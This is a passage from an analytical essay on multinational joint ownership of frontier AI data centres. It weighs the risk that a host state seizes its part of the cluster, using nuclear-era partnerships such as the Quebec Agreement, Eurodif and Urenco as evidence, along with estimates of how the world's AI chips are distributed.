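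The blueprint recommends shared costs, agreed licensing rights and fast decision-making, but its main text has no rules for a member that seizes a facility or leaves. A note adds only that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else.

A partnership of this kind might be less tempting to break than one led by the United States. If France or Japan left with a copy of the joint model, it would still be weaker than the United States and China, so it could hardly dominate the world. As long as the partnership trailed those two countries, its members would also need each other to keep up. The danger is that an outsider such as the United States could offer a key member guaranteed access to a better model, and that member might decide it no longer needed the rest. If the partnership took the lead, a defector could gain far more and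 the commitment problem would return.

### MAGIC, a single exclusive facility

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed preventing races by allowing only one project. Their consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility and share the benefits among all its members. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below 10²⁴ FLOP, or computing operations. That is about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's draft treaty would require the project's approval. An article in TIME brought the idea to a wider audience and cited CERN as a precedent, although CERN never required other countries to stop building accelerators.

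The facility would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups under strict secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to this.

If they agreed to the ban and kept to it, partners would have a strong reason to stay, because leaving could restart a race. But a state that seized the facility would have no rival project to fear. A small host like Singapore could do less with a stolen model than the United States could, but it would also struggle to stop the United States or China from taking the site. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. This would keep some capacity out of any one host's reach, but they warn that it would make security and control harder.

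### Efficient bargains and lasting ones

These proposals mostly address who should own the AI and who should vote. Its owners would also have to decide whose interests it serves when they disagree about the future. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that the most attractive deal may be hard to keep.

In their example, Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so they both prefer the bet.

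Critch and Russell prove a general version for any deal that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other deal would be better for one owner without being worse for another, with each judging by their own beliefs. Under such a deal, the AI gives each owner's interests a weight proportional to

starting weight × probability that the owner had given to what the AI has since observed.

The AI comes to favour the owner who predicted better. If the owners start with the same beliefs, the weights never change.

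Suppose two partners in a cluster start with equal weights. One thinks each year has an 80% chance of fast AI progress, regardless of what happened in earlier years, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. After one fast year, an efficient system would weight their interests 80 to 20. After three fast years, the first partner would have 98.5% of the weight and the second 1.5%, under terms that both would have thought a good deal when they signed.

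The losing partner would then have very little reason to stay. Suppose Bob could try to grab the whole cake but would get nothing if he failed. If he already had half, he would try only if his chance of success were above two-thirds. If he had lost the bet and had no cake, he would try at any odds. Critch and Russell say the benefits depend on the owners still upholding the contract after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where owners can still interfere with the system after building it.

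Partners who want a lasting bargain should therefore accept one that looks less efficient at the start. They could share evidence before signing, which would leave them with fewer disagreements to bet on. They could also guarantee each partner a minimum share. Guaranteeing half the cake would lower Alice's and Bob's expected values by 7 each, but the loser would still have something to protect.

Ordinary voting rules can contain the same kind of bet. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, as reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, members that used the satellites more had more votes on the board. A similar rule for an AI cluster would give more votes to the country that adopted AI fastest, and might let it use those votes to get still more computing time. The 40% cap on the American vote limited that effect at Intelsat, and Forethought's fixed shares would prevent it. But a government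 convinced that it could win alone may refuse a fixed share. Terms that gave it more if it proved right might persuade it to sign, but they would also give its partners the least reason to stay just as it pulled ahead.

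## What partners did in earlier joint projects when the stakes rose

The partners in Urenco, CERN and ITER had little to gain by breaking away. If that is why those projects lasted, partners with more to gain should have been more likely to leave. Nuclear history is the best test, because states have shared both peaceful laboratories and work on the bomb. The record mostly supports this explanation, since several partnerships related to nuclear weapons ended once one side stopped trusting the other or wanting its help. But no partner that broke away came to dominate the rest. At Urenco, a military request in 2026 has so far drawn the owners closer together.

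### Leaving CERN and ITER

Spain left CERN in 1969, mainly to save money. It lost its vote, and its physicists and companies lost some work, but it could still read the laboratory's results. The other members had to cover its contribution or spend less. They had no reason to punish Spain, and they readmitted it in 1983. Yugoslavia, a founding member, had left for similar reasons in 1961. In May 2009, Austria's science minister announced that his country would leave too, which would have saved about €20 million a year. Scientists protested, and the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

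The United States left ITER during the design phase, after Congress refused in 1998 to keep funding it. The US had been one of four equal partners, with Europe, Japan and Russia. The others continued with a smaller machine at about half the cost, a design they had begun to consider before the US left. The US rejoined the talks in 2003 and signed the founding treaty in 2006.

The ITER treaty makes leaving harder. No member could give notice of withdrawal in the first ten years, a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, and Europe, as host, cannot leave at all. But a member can break its promise to pay without giving notice. For 2008, the US Congress approved only about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for ITER.

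In each of these cases, the departing state left because its share of the project was worth less to it than what it paid. None of them tried to take anything from the others. The departures are good evidence that a joint project can survive the loss of a member, but we can infer little from them about what a partner would do if it had a chance to seize something valuable.

Partners can also push a country out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN decided to end its cooperation with Russia, which had been an observer but never a full member. The cooperation ended on 30 November 2024. ITER kept Russia as a member. Each ITER member builds different parts of one machine, and in November 2022 Russia shipped a 200-tonne ring magnet from St Petersburg to the site in France. CERN could run its accelerator without Russia, while ITER would have had to find someone else to make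 Russia's parts.

### Iran's share of a French plant

France and several other European countries founded the company Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over Sweden's 10% stake through a Franco-Iranian holding company. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards the plant and expected a tenth of the output in return.

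The government that took power in the 1979 revolution cancelled most of Iran's nuclear plans and stopped paying. Eurodif wanted compensation for the broken purchase contract and asked French courts to freeze the repayment of the loan. Iran later revived its nuclear programme and asked for the uranium as well as the money, but France refused to deliver the uranium. In a 1991 settlement, France repaid the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its shares but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

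Both sides had broken promises, but France was in the stronger position once they fell out. It had the plant, the uranium and the courts, and the other owners could use the output that Iran had expected. Iran eventually recovered most of the money it was owed through negotiation and litigation, but it had no comparable way to get the uranium. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home, so refusing to deliver Iran's share may have harmed France and its allies far more than giving up a tenth of one plant's output would have.

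The same could happen to a minority partner in a joint AI cluster. If the host cut off the partner's computing time, a court might later award the partner the value of its shares, but by then the other partners might have finished training the model it helped pay for.

### Britain and the American bomb

Britain was ahead of the United States in planning an atomic bomb in the summer of 1941. That October, President Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. The British did not hurry to accept. Over the next year, the Americans put much more money and labour into the project and came to need British help much less. In January 1943, about 15 months after Roosevelt's offer, they began to withhold any information that Britain could not use during the war.

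British officials considered building their own plants, but doing so in wartime would have taken too many workers and too much money. Churchill instead pressed Roosevelt to restore the exchange, and on 19 August 1943 the two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement. Its main terms were that:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
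- Neither would give information about it to a third party without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide how far Britain could share in any industrial and commercial benefits after the war.

A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work from Washington. Britain and the United States both had to consent to the bomb's use, an early form of k-of-n approval (here, two of two). On 4 July 1945, British representatives on the committee consented to its use against Japan. We don't know whether the rule would have held if they had refused. The bombs, the aircraft and the factories were all American, so Britain's veto depended on the United States keeping to the agreement.

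In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war unless both countries chose to end it. Roosevelt died in April 1945. The wartime agreements were secret and had never gone to Congress, and most members who voted on atomic policy in 1946 did not know about them. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, made most atomic information secret and ended its exchange with other countries, including Britain.

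The United States gained less from excluding Britain than the stakes suggest. It already had the bomb and the production plants, so the exclusion only freed it from a partner's claims and kept its methods secret for longer. Its monopoly lasted until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. While it lasted, the monopoly was weaker than it sounds, because the US had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948.

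The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from the designs of plants it had helped to plan, but Britain could still build its own bomb and bargain with uranium. The scientists it had sent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, took their knowledge home. Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested it on 3 October 1952, six years and two months after the Act. It also had a claim on uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which the two countries bought together and the Americans badly needed. In January 1948, Britain gave up its say over the use of the bomb and let the US have the Congo's ore for two years, in return for a limited exchange of technical information. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

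The episode fits the commitment problem well in one respect. Power shifted quickly towards one partner, and promises made before the shift were not kept. But the US broke with Britain because Congress wanted to protect a secret, not to dominate its partner. Congress had just learned of Soviet spies in Canada's part of the project. The British team at Los Alamos also included a spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the bomb and probably brought its first test forward by a year or more. A partner can therefore be shut out as a security risk even if nobody fears it as a rival.

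### Soviet help for China's bomb

On 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union agreed to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make one. Soviet engineers were also helping China build an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and other nuclear facilities. China owned the plants, so this was aid rather than joint ownership, but China depended on Soviet designs and experts much as a junior partner depends on a host.

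The Soviet Union withdrew in two steps. According to a Chinese government statement of August 1963, Moscow refused on 20 June 1959 to supply the sample bomb and the data. In the summer of 1960, it recalled its experts from civil as well as nuclear projects in China. By then the two governments were quarrelling over ideology and China's willingness to risk war with the United States. Moscow was also negotiating a ban on nuclear tests with Washington and London, and arming China would have made those talks harder.

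The Soviet Union avoided giving a bomb to a neighbour it no longer trusted, but it lost its influence over the Chinese programme. China never received the sample bomb or the remaining designs, and it lost the people who could explain the machinery. But it still had the unfinished plants and its Soviet-trained scientists, and it tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, five years and four months after the refusal. Khrushchev could perhaps have bombed the Chinese plants, but he was not interested in acting against them when American officials raised the idea with him in 1963.

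In the US case, the partner that had pulled ahead lost interest in sharing. The Soviet case is closer to Fearon's account of a declining state, because Moscow acted just before the most valuable transfer was due, to stop a weaker partner from catching up. For a joint AI cluster, the equivalent moment would be shortly before the host had to give its partners copies of a much more powerful model.

France ended a project that came closer to joint ownership. In April 1958, the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to share the cost of an enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June and cancelled the deal. France had to pay for the plant alone, but gained sole control of what became a source of uranium for its weapons. West Germany and Italy lost a share in a military technology that neither could easily have built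 at home. Construction had not begun, so they had no machinery to copy, no investment to recover, and little choice but to accept the decision.

Britain and China each built a bomb within about six years of losing their partner's help. The partner that withdrew gained little from the delay, because a few dozen bombs did not let their owner disarm everyone else. In AI, the same delay could matter far more. If progress were as fast as in Forethought's example of an intelligence explosion, a partner that was even one year behind might never get a chance to catch up.

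### The British request to Urenco

Urenco's owners are now dealing with a military demand from one of the partners, Britain. British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, a highly enriched uranium (HEU) that can also be used in bombs. Britain stopped making HEU for military use in 1962 and has since obtained it from the United States, which ended all HEU production in 1992 and no longer has a plant that can make it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) links the British plan to doubts about whether American supplies will continue.

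The British government announced in November 2024 that it was exploring ways to make reactor fuel for defence again. According to UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024), the government promised to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and with the voluntary moratorium on producing fissile material that Britain has observed since 1995. Urenco, which runs Britain's only working enrichment plant, at Capenhurst in north-west England, announced on 29 June 2026 that the government had formally asked for its help.

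The 1970 Treaty of Almelo governs Urenco. The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff added France and governs the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes the centrifuges. Urenco and the French nuclear company Orano each own half of ETC. The next table lists Britain's options, based on the International Panel on Fissile Materials' reading of the treaties.

| What Britain might do | What the treaties say | What could still stop it |
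|---|---|---|
| Make uranium for weapons in Urenco's plant | Almelo forbids it | The treaty itself |
| Make submarine fuel in Urenco's plant | Almelo does not forbid it, but the plant must stay under international safeguards | Urenco's other owners, who would probably refuse |
| Build a separate state plant for submarine fuel | Neither treaty forbids it, because both restrict only commercial use outside the partnership | ETC's owners, who could refuse to supply centrifuges |
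| Use the technology for weapons in a separate plant | Almelo's ban applies to joint companies and to states without nuclear weapons, so it does not cover Britain | Britain's own moratorium, and ETC's owners |

Safeguards would not be much of an obstacle to military production at Capenhurst. Under Britain's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, the plant would stay on the inspection list, but Britain could legally withdraw military material from inspection. The Panel still thinks a separate plant is more practical, because Urenco's partners set up the company for civil purposes and would probably not want it to run a military plant.

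A separate plant would also avoid the partners' strongest formal power. The newspaper taz reports that Mareike Hermeier, a Left party member of the German parliament, argues that the consensus rule on Urenco's Joint Committee gives Germany a veto. But consensus only lets a government block decisions the committee has to make. Neither the Joint Committee nor the four-government committee set up at Cardiff has an explicit power to refuse centrifuges to one of its own members. They have that power over outsiders, and the US needed separate treaties before it could get centrifuges.

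An attempt to sell Urenco in 2013 went differently because a sale did need the committee's approval. As Hibbs and Rengifo described at the time, Britain wanted to sell its third to reduce the national debt, and the two German utilities had wanted to sell for over a decade. The Dutch government had doubts and agreed to sell only if the three governments could veto later share sales and dismiss directors who put security at risk. Other sellers and possible buyers complained that these conditions would drive investors away, and thirteen years later Urenco still has the same owners.

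### The veto through the centrifuge company

The Panel thinks the partners could instead stop a British military plant through ETC's board. The Netherlands, Germany or France could tell its representatives to vote against supplying the centrifuges. The Cardiff treaty guarantees supply to its members, but the Panel thinks the guarantee would not cover a military plant. The vote would be an internal company decision that the partners' parliaments and the public might never see.

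This veto is clearest for France, because Orano holds half of ETC. The Dutch and German vetoes are weaker, because each country has only a third of Urenco, which holds the other half, and the Panel does not explain how one owner could control Urenco's vote. The German third belongs to RWE and E.ON, so the German government would also have to persuade two private companies to act for it.

The Dutch government has given no sign that it wants to use such a veto. In his answer to parliament on the day of Urenco's announcement, the foreign minister wrote that Britain had reserved the right, when Urenco was founded, to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco is obliged to cooperate (Berendsen, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). He added that the plan is compatible with international law and contributes to the collective security of the Netherlands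 and its allies.

The Panel is not sure whether anyone wrote down the British reservation in 1970, but notes that the treaty leaves room for one. A vote against Britain at ETC could itself break the original bargain if the minister is right about the obligation, but if he is wrong, the Dutch government gave up a way to resist without trying it. Laka, a Dutch foundation critical of nuclear power, takes the second view. According to junge Welt's *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, the foundation accuses the minister of abandoning the strict separation of civil and military nuclear work, and fears that Capenhurst could enrich uranium to any level the British defence ministry wants. The Dutch government says that only Capenhurst will be involved, not the plants in Almelo or Germany.

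Germany also accepted the plan. Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder* reports that a state secretary told the Left party in July that the plan was in line with the NPT and the Almelo treaty, and that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany. But the German government will not say whether ETC, or Urenco's research arm in the German town of Gronau, is helping. taz's *Atomare Rüstung* reports that the government has refused to show members of parliament the relevant papers, even in the room where they can normally read secret documents. The Panel thinks France is very unlikely to object, because its own enrichment plant uses ETC centrifuges and supplies uranium for French naval reactors.

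In November 2026, newspapers reported that the German government planned to buy RWE's and E.ON's shares in Urenco. The evidence was a new €4 billion item in the draft 2027 budget for buying shares in unnamed energy companies. At that price, all of Urenco would be worth about €12 billion. Reuters' *L'Allemagne lorgne sur les participations de RWE et E.ON* reports that the ministry, Urenco and both utilities declined to comment. *Gjermania planifikon të blejë aksionet e RWE dhe E.ON në Urenco* cites unnamed sources who told Reuters that the deal would not close before mid-2027.

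The utilities are uneasy about Urenco's growing military role and see little use for their shares now that Germany has given up nuclear power, according to AWP's *Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Anteil an Urenco für 4 Milliarden Euro*. taz reports that the German government acted at Britain's request and because the United States might otherwise have bought in. The higher stakes have therefore made the private owners want to sell and the state want to buy. A purchase would also give Berlin its own voice in the company, which it could use to support the British plan or, later, to resist it.

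If the project goes ahead, Britain will gain a supply of submarine fuel that does not depend on Washington. The partners' civil company will no longer be clearly separate from the British deterrent, but the other partners will keep their profits and uranium enrichment. They will also be no less safe from Britain, which already has nuclear weapons and is their ally. The project raises the stakes for the company but does not give one partner new power over the others, whereas a decisive lead in AI would. Urenco's calm response is therefore good evidence that partners can accept a military use they regard as shared defence, but weak evidence of how they would respond to one that threatens them.

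### Spreading the plants so that seizure would not pay

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, was an American plan for dealing with a partner that might seize a dangerous plant. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee that commissioned it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the consultants who wrote it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The report argued that treaties and inspectors could not control national atomic programmes. A country that legally ran its own enrichment plant could secretly divert some of the uranium, and inspectors would have to detect small diversions from a large, lawful operation.

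The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run every plant able to make bomb material and do its own research on atomic weapons. Countries could keep safer work, such as small research reactors. Inspection would then be much simpler, because any country that mined uranium or built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

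The authority's plants would still have to stand on some country's soil, and the report accepted that the country could seize them. It therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations in what it called a strategic balance. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions at once, and it would gain no decisive lead because the other countries would have similar plants on their own territory.

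Suppose five countries each host an equal share of the authority's capacity. A country that seizes its plants has a fifth, and the other four have four-fifths between them if they act together. A country that hosts half can match all the others combined, and if it hosts everything, the others have to start from nothing. Spreading the plants therefore reduces T, the prize for defecting in the earlier formula, but doesn't make a seizure less likely to succeed.

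Forethought's plan, which would put half of the data centres in the United States, is the middle case. It would leave the other partners with a large reserve, but only if they stayed united and could run the joint models without American help.

The balance also depends on how quickly output grows. Suppose each plant can make enough material for one bomb a month, and one country begins four months before the others notice. It stays four bombs ahead, but that lead matters less as everyone's stockpile grows. If the acceleration of AI research became self-sustaining, a four-month head start could instead grow, even among countries with equal numbers of chips, so early detection would matter more.

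No government ever tested the plan. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. At the end of the year, 10 of the 12 members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report based on the American proposal, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposal went no further.

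The two sides disagreed over the period before the balance existed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while only the United States had bombs, relying on an American promise to hand them over later. The United States would have had to disarm before it knew whether the Soviet Union would accept control. Joint ownership of AI would face the same difficulty if one country were far ahead, since the other countries would have to give up their own projects before the leader had moved enough chips abroad to make those countries safe. It would be easier to agree on a balance before any country had such a lead.

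### A small and selective record

Three of the partnerships described here bore directly on nuclear weapons, and all three ended with one side breaking away: the Anglo-American one in 1946, the Sino-Soviet one in 1959–60 and the plan for Pierrelatte in 1958. Three cases are too few to be conclusive. Even if historians had picked them at random, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Counting Urenco in 2026 as a fourth case that has held so far would lower that figure to about 25%.

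These cases are not a random sample, because dramatic breaks leave archives and famous dates, while military partnerships that work quietly attract less attention. For example, the Anglo-American exchange of weapons information that resumed in 1958 has lasted nearly seven decades, and counting it separately from the wartime partnership would change the tally again. The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because governments refused to start the riskiest projects. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have been the best test of joint ownership under high stakes, but it failed before anything was jointly owned.

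The peaceful projects lasted partly because their founders kept the most dangerous work out of them. CERN's convention bars military work, the Almelo treaty forbids Urenco from making uranium for weapons, and armed forces built their classified satellites outside Intelsat. Because members did not share their most valuable secrets, a partner that broke away could not take them. Partners in a frontier AI cluster could not easily keep dangerous work separate, because a model that writes software for one ministry may also find weaknesses in another country's networks. They would have to include the dangerous capability in the joint project or give up sharing a frontier project.

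None of the high-stakes partnerships was full joint ownership. Britain had a place on a committee but no share in the American factories, China received aid, and West Germany and Italy never had a plant to share. None of the partnerships had a kill switch or locked files, and none spread the plants among the partners. The cases are fair evidence that a signed agreement alone does not keep a partner to its commitments once its position has changed, but they don't show whether better-designed ownership would have done so.

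## What a defecting partner could take from a joint cluster

A partner that broke away and seized a joint data centre would get only some of the project's chips, perhaps the model weights, and whichever staff agreed to stay. This is not the same as leading the world in AI, so the value of these assets depends on how much they improve the partner's chance of a decisive lead.

Suppose such a lead is worth 1,000 to a partner. If the partner left the project with nothing, it would have a 2% chance of gaining the lead alone. If it also seized the cluster, the chance would be 5%. Seizing the cluster is therefore worth 30, the increase of three percentage points multiplied by 1,000. Aarne and Petrie compare types of agreement in a similar way, by asking which would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. A stronger partner might have a 40% chance alone and 45% with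 the cluster. Seizing the cluster would add 50 to the 400 it could expect from leaving with nothing, so guarding the data centre would remove only a small part of its temptation to defect.

### What a defector would keep and lose

| Asset | What the defector could keep | What it would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The buildings and chips on its soil | The partners' sites |
| Model weights | A copy, if it can decrypt one | Later versions that the partners train |
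| Know-how | Whatever its own engineers know, and the software on its servers | Methods that only foreign colleagues know |
| Staff | Its own citizens, and foreigners who agree to stay | Everyone who leaves |
| Money and supplies | Equipment the partners have already paid for | Their future payments, chips and machinery |

The host is most certain to gain the chips, because they are already installed and connected to power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists proprietary software, training data and model weights among such a building's other valuable contents. A partner without a site could hardly take the hardware. Brookings notes that single Nvidia chips are small enough to smuggle, but OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December 2025.

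Replacing lost sites would take years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large AI data centre typically takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning, and projects vary a lot (the first phase at Abilene took 13 months). If the US seized the half of a US-German cluster that it hosted, it could rebuild the other half about 18 months before Germany could replace the half it had lost.

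Know-how is harder to seize. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee writes that a model's weights reveal its architecture but little about how its developers trained it. But he says a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal the training methods if someone asked it the right questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that frontier developers rely on trade secrets more than patents, so a defector could not look the methods up either.

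A partner that seized a joint cluster would need people who knew its systems. The Initiative's 2025 blueprint suggests that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. One company's trouble is weak evidence, but a host that drove away its foreign engineers could have a similar problem. Forethought expects foreign researchers to be nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant, and a seizure would confirm their fear.

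An American breakaway would also end investment from the other eight founders, who contribute in proportion to their equity in Forethought's plan. It would deter buyers for any shares still on sale.

### Half of a cluster of 100 units

Suppose a joint cluster has 100 units of computing power, and the host state seizes the 50 units on its territory. If no one outside the partnership has frontier computing power, the host now has half of the world's total. If outside rivals hold 300 units, the same seizure gives it 50 of 400, or 12.5%.

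Now suppose only the host keeps usable weights. Its former partners still have 50 units, but no frontier model to run on them. The table includes computing power only if its owner has a frontier model, which the outside rivals are assumed to have.

| Who has usable weights after the seizure | Host's share if there are no outside rivals | Host's share if rivals hold 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| The host and its former partners | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) |
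| Only the host | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50 of 350 (14%) |

Depriving the partners of the weights doubles the host's share when the project has no competitors, but barely changes it when rivals have their own models. The partners could train a replacement. If the original run took three months on all 100 units, repeating it on their 50 would take six months, provided they still had the data and methods and could link their sites. With no competitors, the host would have the world's only frontier model for those six months, and its advantage would depend on how fast AI was improving. If locks on the weights left neither side with a usable copy, both would start again with 50 units.

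Seized chips also lose their value quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If everyone else's stock grew at that rate while the host could buy nothing, the host's 12.5% share would fall to 5.4% after a year and 2.2% after two. Its share of the world's capacity to run AI agents would fall faster, because newer chips are particularly good at that work. Epoch AI found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. A host that expected its suppliers to cut it off would therefore have to use its advantage quickly, while one that could keep buying chips would have more time.

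### Where the world's AI chips are

The 300 units outside the cluster are invented, but several organisations have estimated how the world's computing power is divided. The Oxford Martin blueprint uses Epoch AI's data on known clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records and Chinese production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner rather than by location.

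| Measure | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5% |
| AI computing power added since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | not given |
| Leading AI chips, by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | not given |

All three put the US far ahead, but the Chinese share is uncertain. The shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), 75% for the US and 15% for China, are of its own dataset, not of the world total. Datasets of this kind miss most chips. For October 2025, for example, the blueprint counts the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

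The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. The count by owner leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total.

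Which chips a government could seize depends mostly on where they are, whoever owns them. Ownership matters more for which chips the government could use afterwards, since it may be able to give orders to its own companies abroad.

### Who could use a stolen copy

Every partner that copied the weights would get the same file, but those with more AI chips could do far more with it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies, so each country needs chips in proportion to how much it uses the model. By the blueprint's count, the United States could run nearly 14 times as many copies at once as the other six G7 countries combined. Australia and South Korea, both founders in Forethought's plan, have no publicly known major AI chip cluster in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

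*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that stealing a model saves the thief the cost of training it, but that this saving shrinks about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improve. A thief who took a model a year after it was trained for $1 billion would save only about $250 million. The thief would still have to pay to run the model. If future models rely more on long computation for each task, running one as widely as today's leading models are run could cost much more than training it.

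A small partner could still do damage, because a few copies of the model might be enough to attack another country's computer networks. It could also sell the weights. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for them, but doubts they would be worth that much while open models are only a couple of months behind. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth more. In his example, a lagging country steals a model that makes its developer's research five times as fast, to get the same boost. That country would need plenty of chips to run the extra experiments.

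China has the second-largest stock of chips, so after the United States it could probably gain the most from a copy of the model weights. Belfield considers a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and calls the risks of espionage and model theft very high. Forethought would encourage China to join its proposed project, but not as a founder, so China would host none of the data centres and hold no part of the encrypted weights.

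The United States has the largest incentive to defect, and most of that incentive comes from chips outside the cluster. Suppose the host in the example is the United States and the 300 outside units are commercial chips, which a treaty bars from frontier training. If 72% of them are on American soil, as in Epoch's estimate, the US could break the treaty without touching the joint cluster and use 216 of the world's 400 units, or 54%. Seizing its half of the cluster as well would raise that to 66.5%. A partner with 1% of the outside chips and five units of the cluster would have 0.75% of the world's units from its outside chips alone and 2% with both.

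The seized chips would make up less than a fifth of the chips available to the United States for its own project. Even if the partners could disable every machine in the joint data centres, the larger stock of commercial chips would be unaffected. The partners would also need a way to keep those chips out of frontier training.

### Monopoly and the size of the prize

Forethought wants its project to have at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI. That would give the partners time to pause, let them ban particularly dangerous uses, and make the weights easier to protect. To get decisively ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. All of this would restrain a race but also make the project more valuable to seize.

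Let m be the project's share of the world's frontier computing power, and h the host's share of the project. The partners jointly control m, and the host can seize h × m. With the cluster still at 100 units, the figures are:

| Computing power outside the project | Share under joint control | Share a host with half the cluster can seize | Share a host with a quarter can seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 25% |
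| 100 units | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 300 units | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 900 units | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

The more computing power rivals have, the less a host gains by seizing the cluster, but the partners' control over AI development falls in the same proportion. The incentive to defect may fall faster than these shares suggest, because a host with 50 units has little hope of dominating rivals with 300, while one that faces only its former partners might win.

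Spreading the chips across several countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread its plants, reduces what any one host can seize and keeps joint control intact, but it gives more countries something to seize. If Forethought's eight other founders divided their half of a 100-unit cluster equally, Australia would host 6.25 units. That is too little to dominate anyone, but far more frontier computing power than Australia has today, and it could be worth a lot to a larger power that offered Australia a deal.

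A partnership of mid-sized economies would give a host little temptation to seize the project, but it would also do little to slow a race between the United States and China. By the Oxford Martin blueprint's count, the six G7 countries other than the United States together had less than 6% of the total chips in the G7 and China. If they had pooled them all, a country hosting half of the pool could have seized less than 3% of that total. The blueprint argues that such a project could still make its members richer, strengthen their armed forces and give them more say over international rules without dominating the frontier.

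## Controls built into the cluster

A host state that seizes a data centre has the chips, the power supply and the police. A technical control can still constrain the state if part of the control is out of the state's reach, because that part is abroad, depends on keys that other partners hold, or is sealed inside the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, and four would require an authority's approval before a training run.

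They regard shutting down a whole facility as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power from one point. But they assume at first that inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips. A host could end that access on the first day of a seizure, and its own staff would then control the power switch.

### Sites in several countries

Spreading the sites among several countries, as in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, limits what any one host can seize and needs no new technology. Under Forethought's plan, half of the cluster would be outside the United States. The United States would need troops or hackers to reach that half, but it could still use the half at home.

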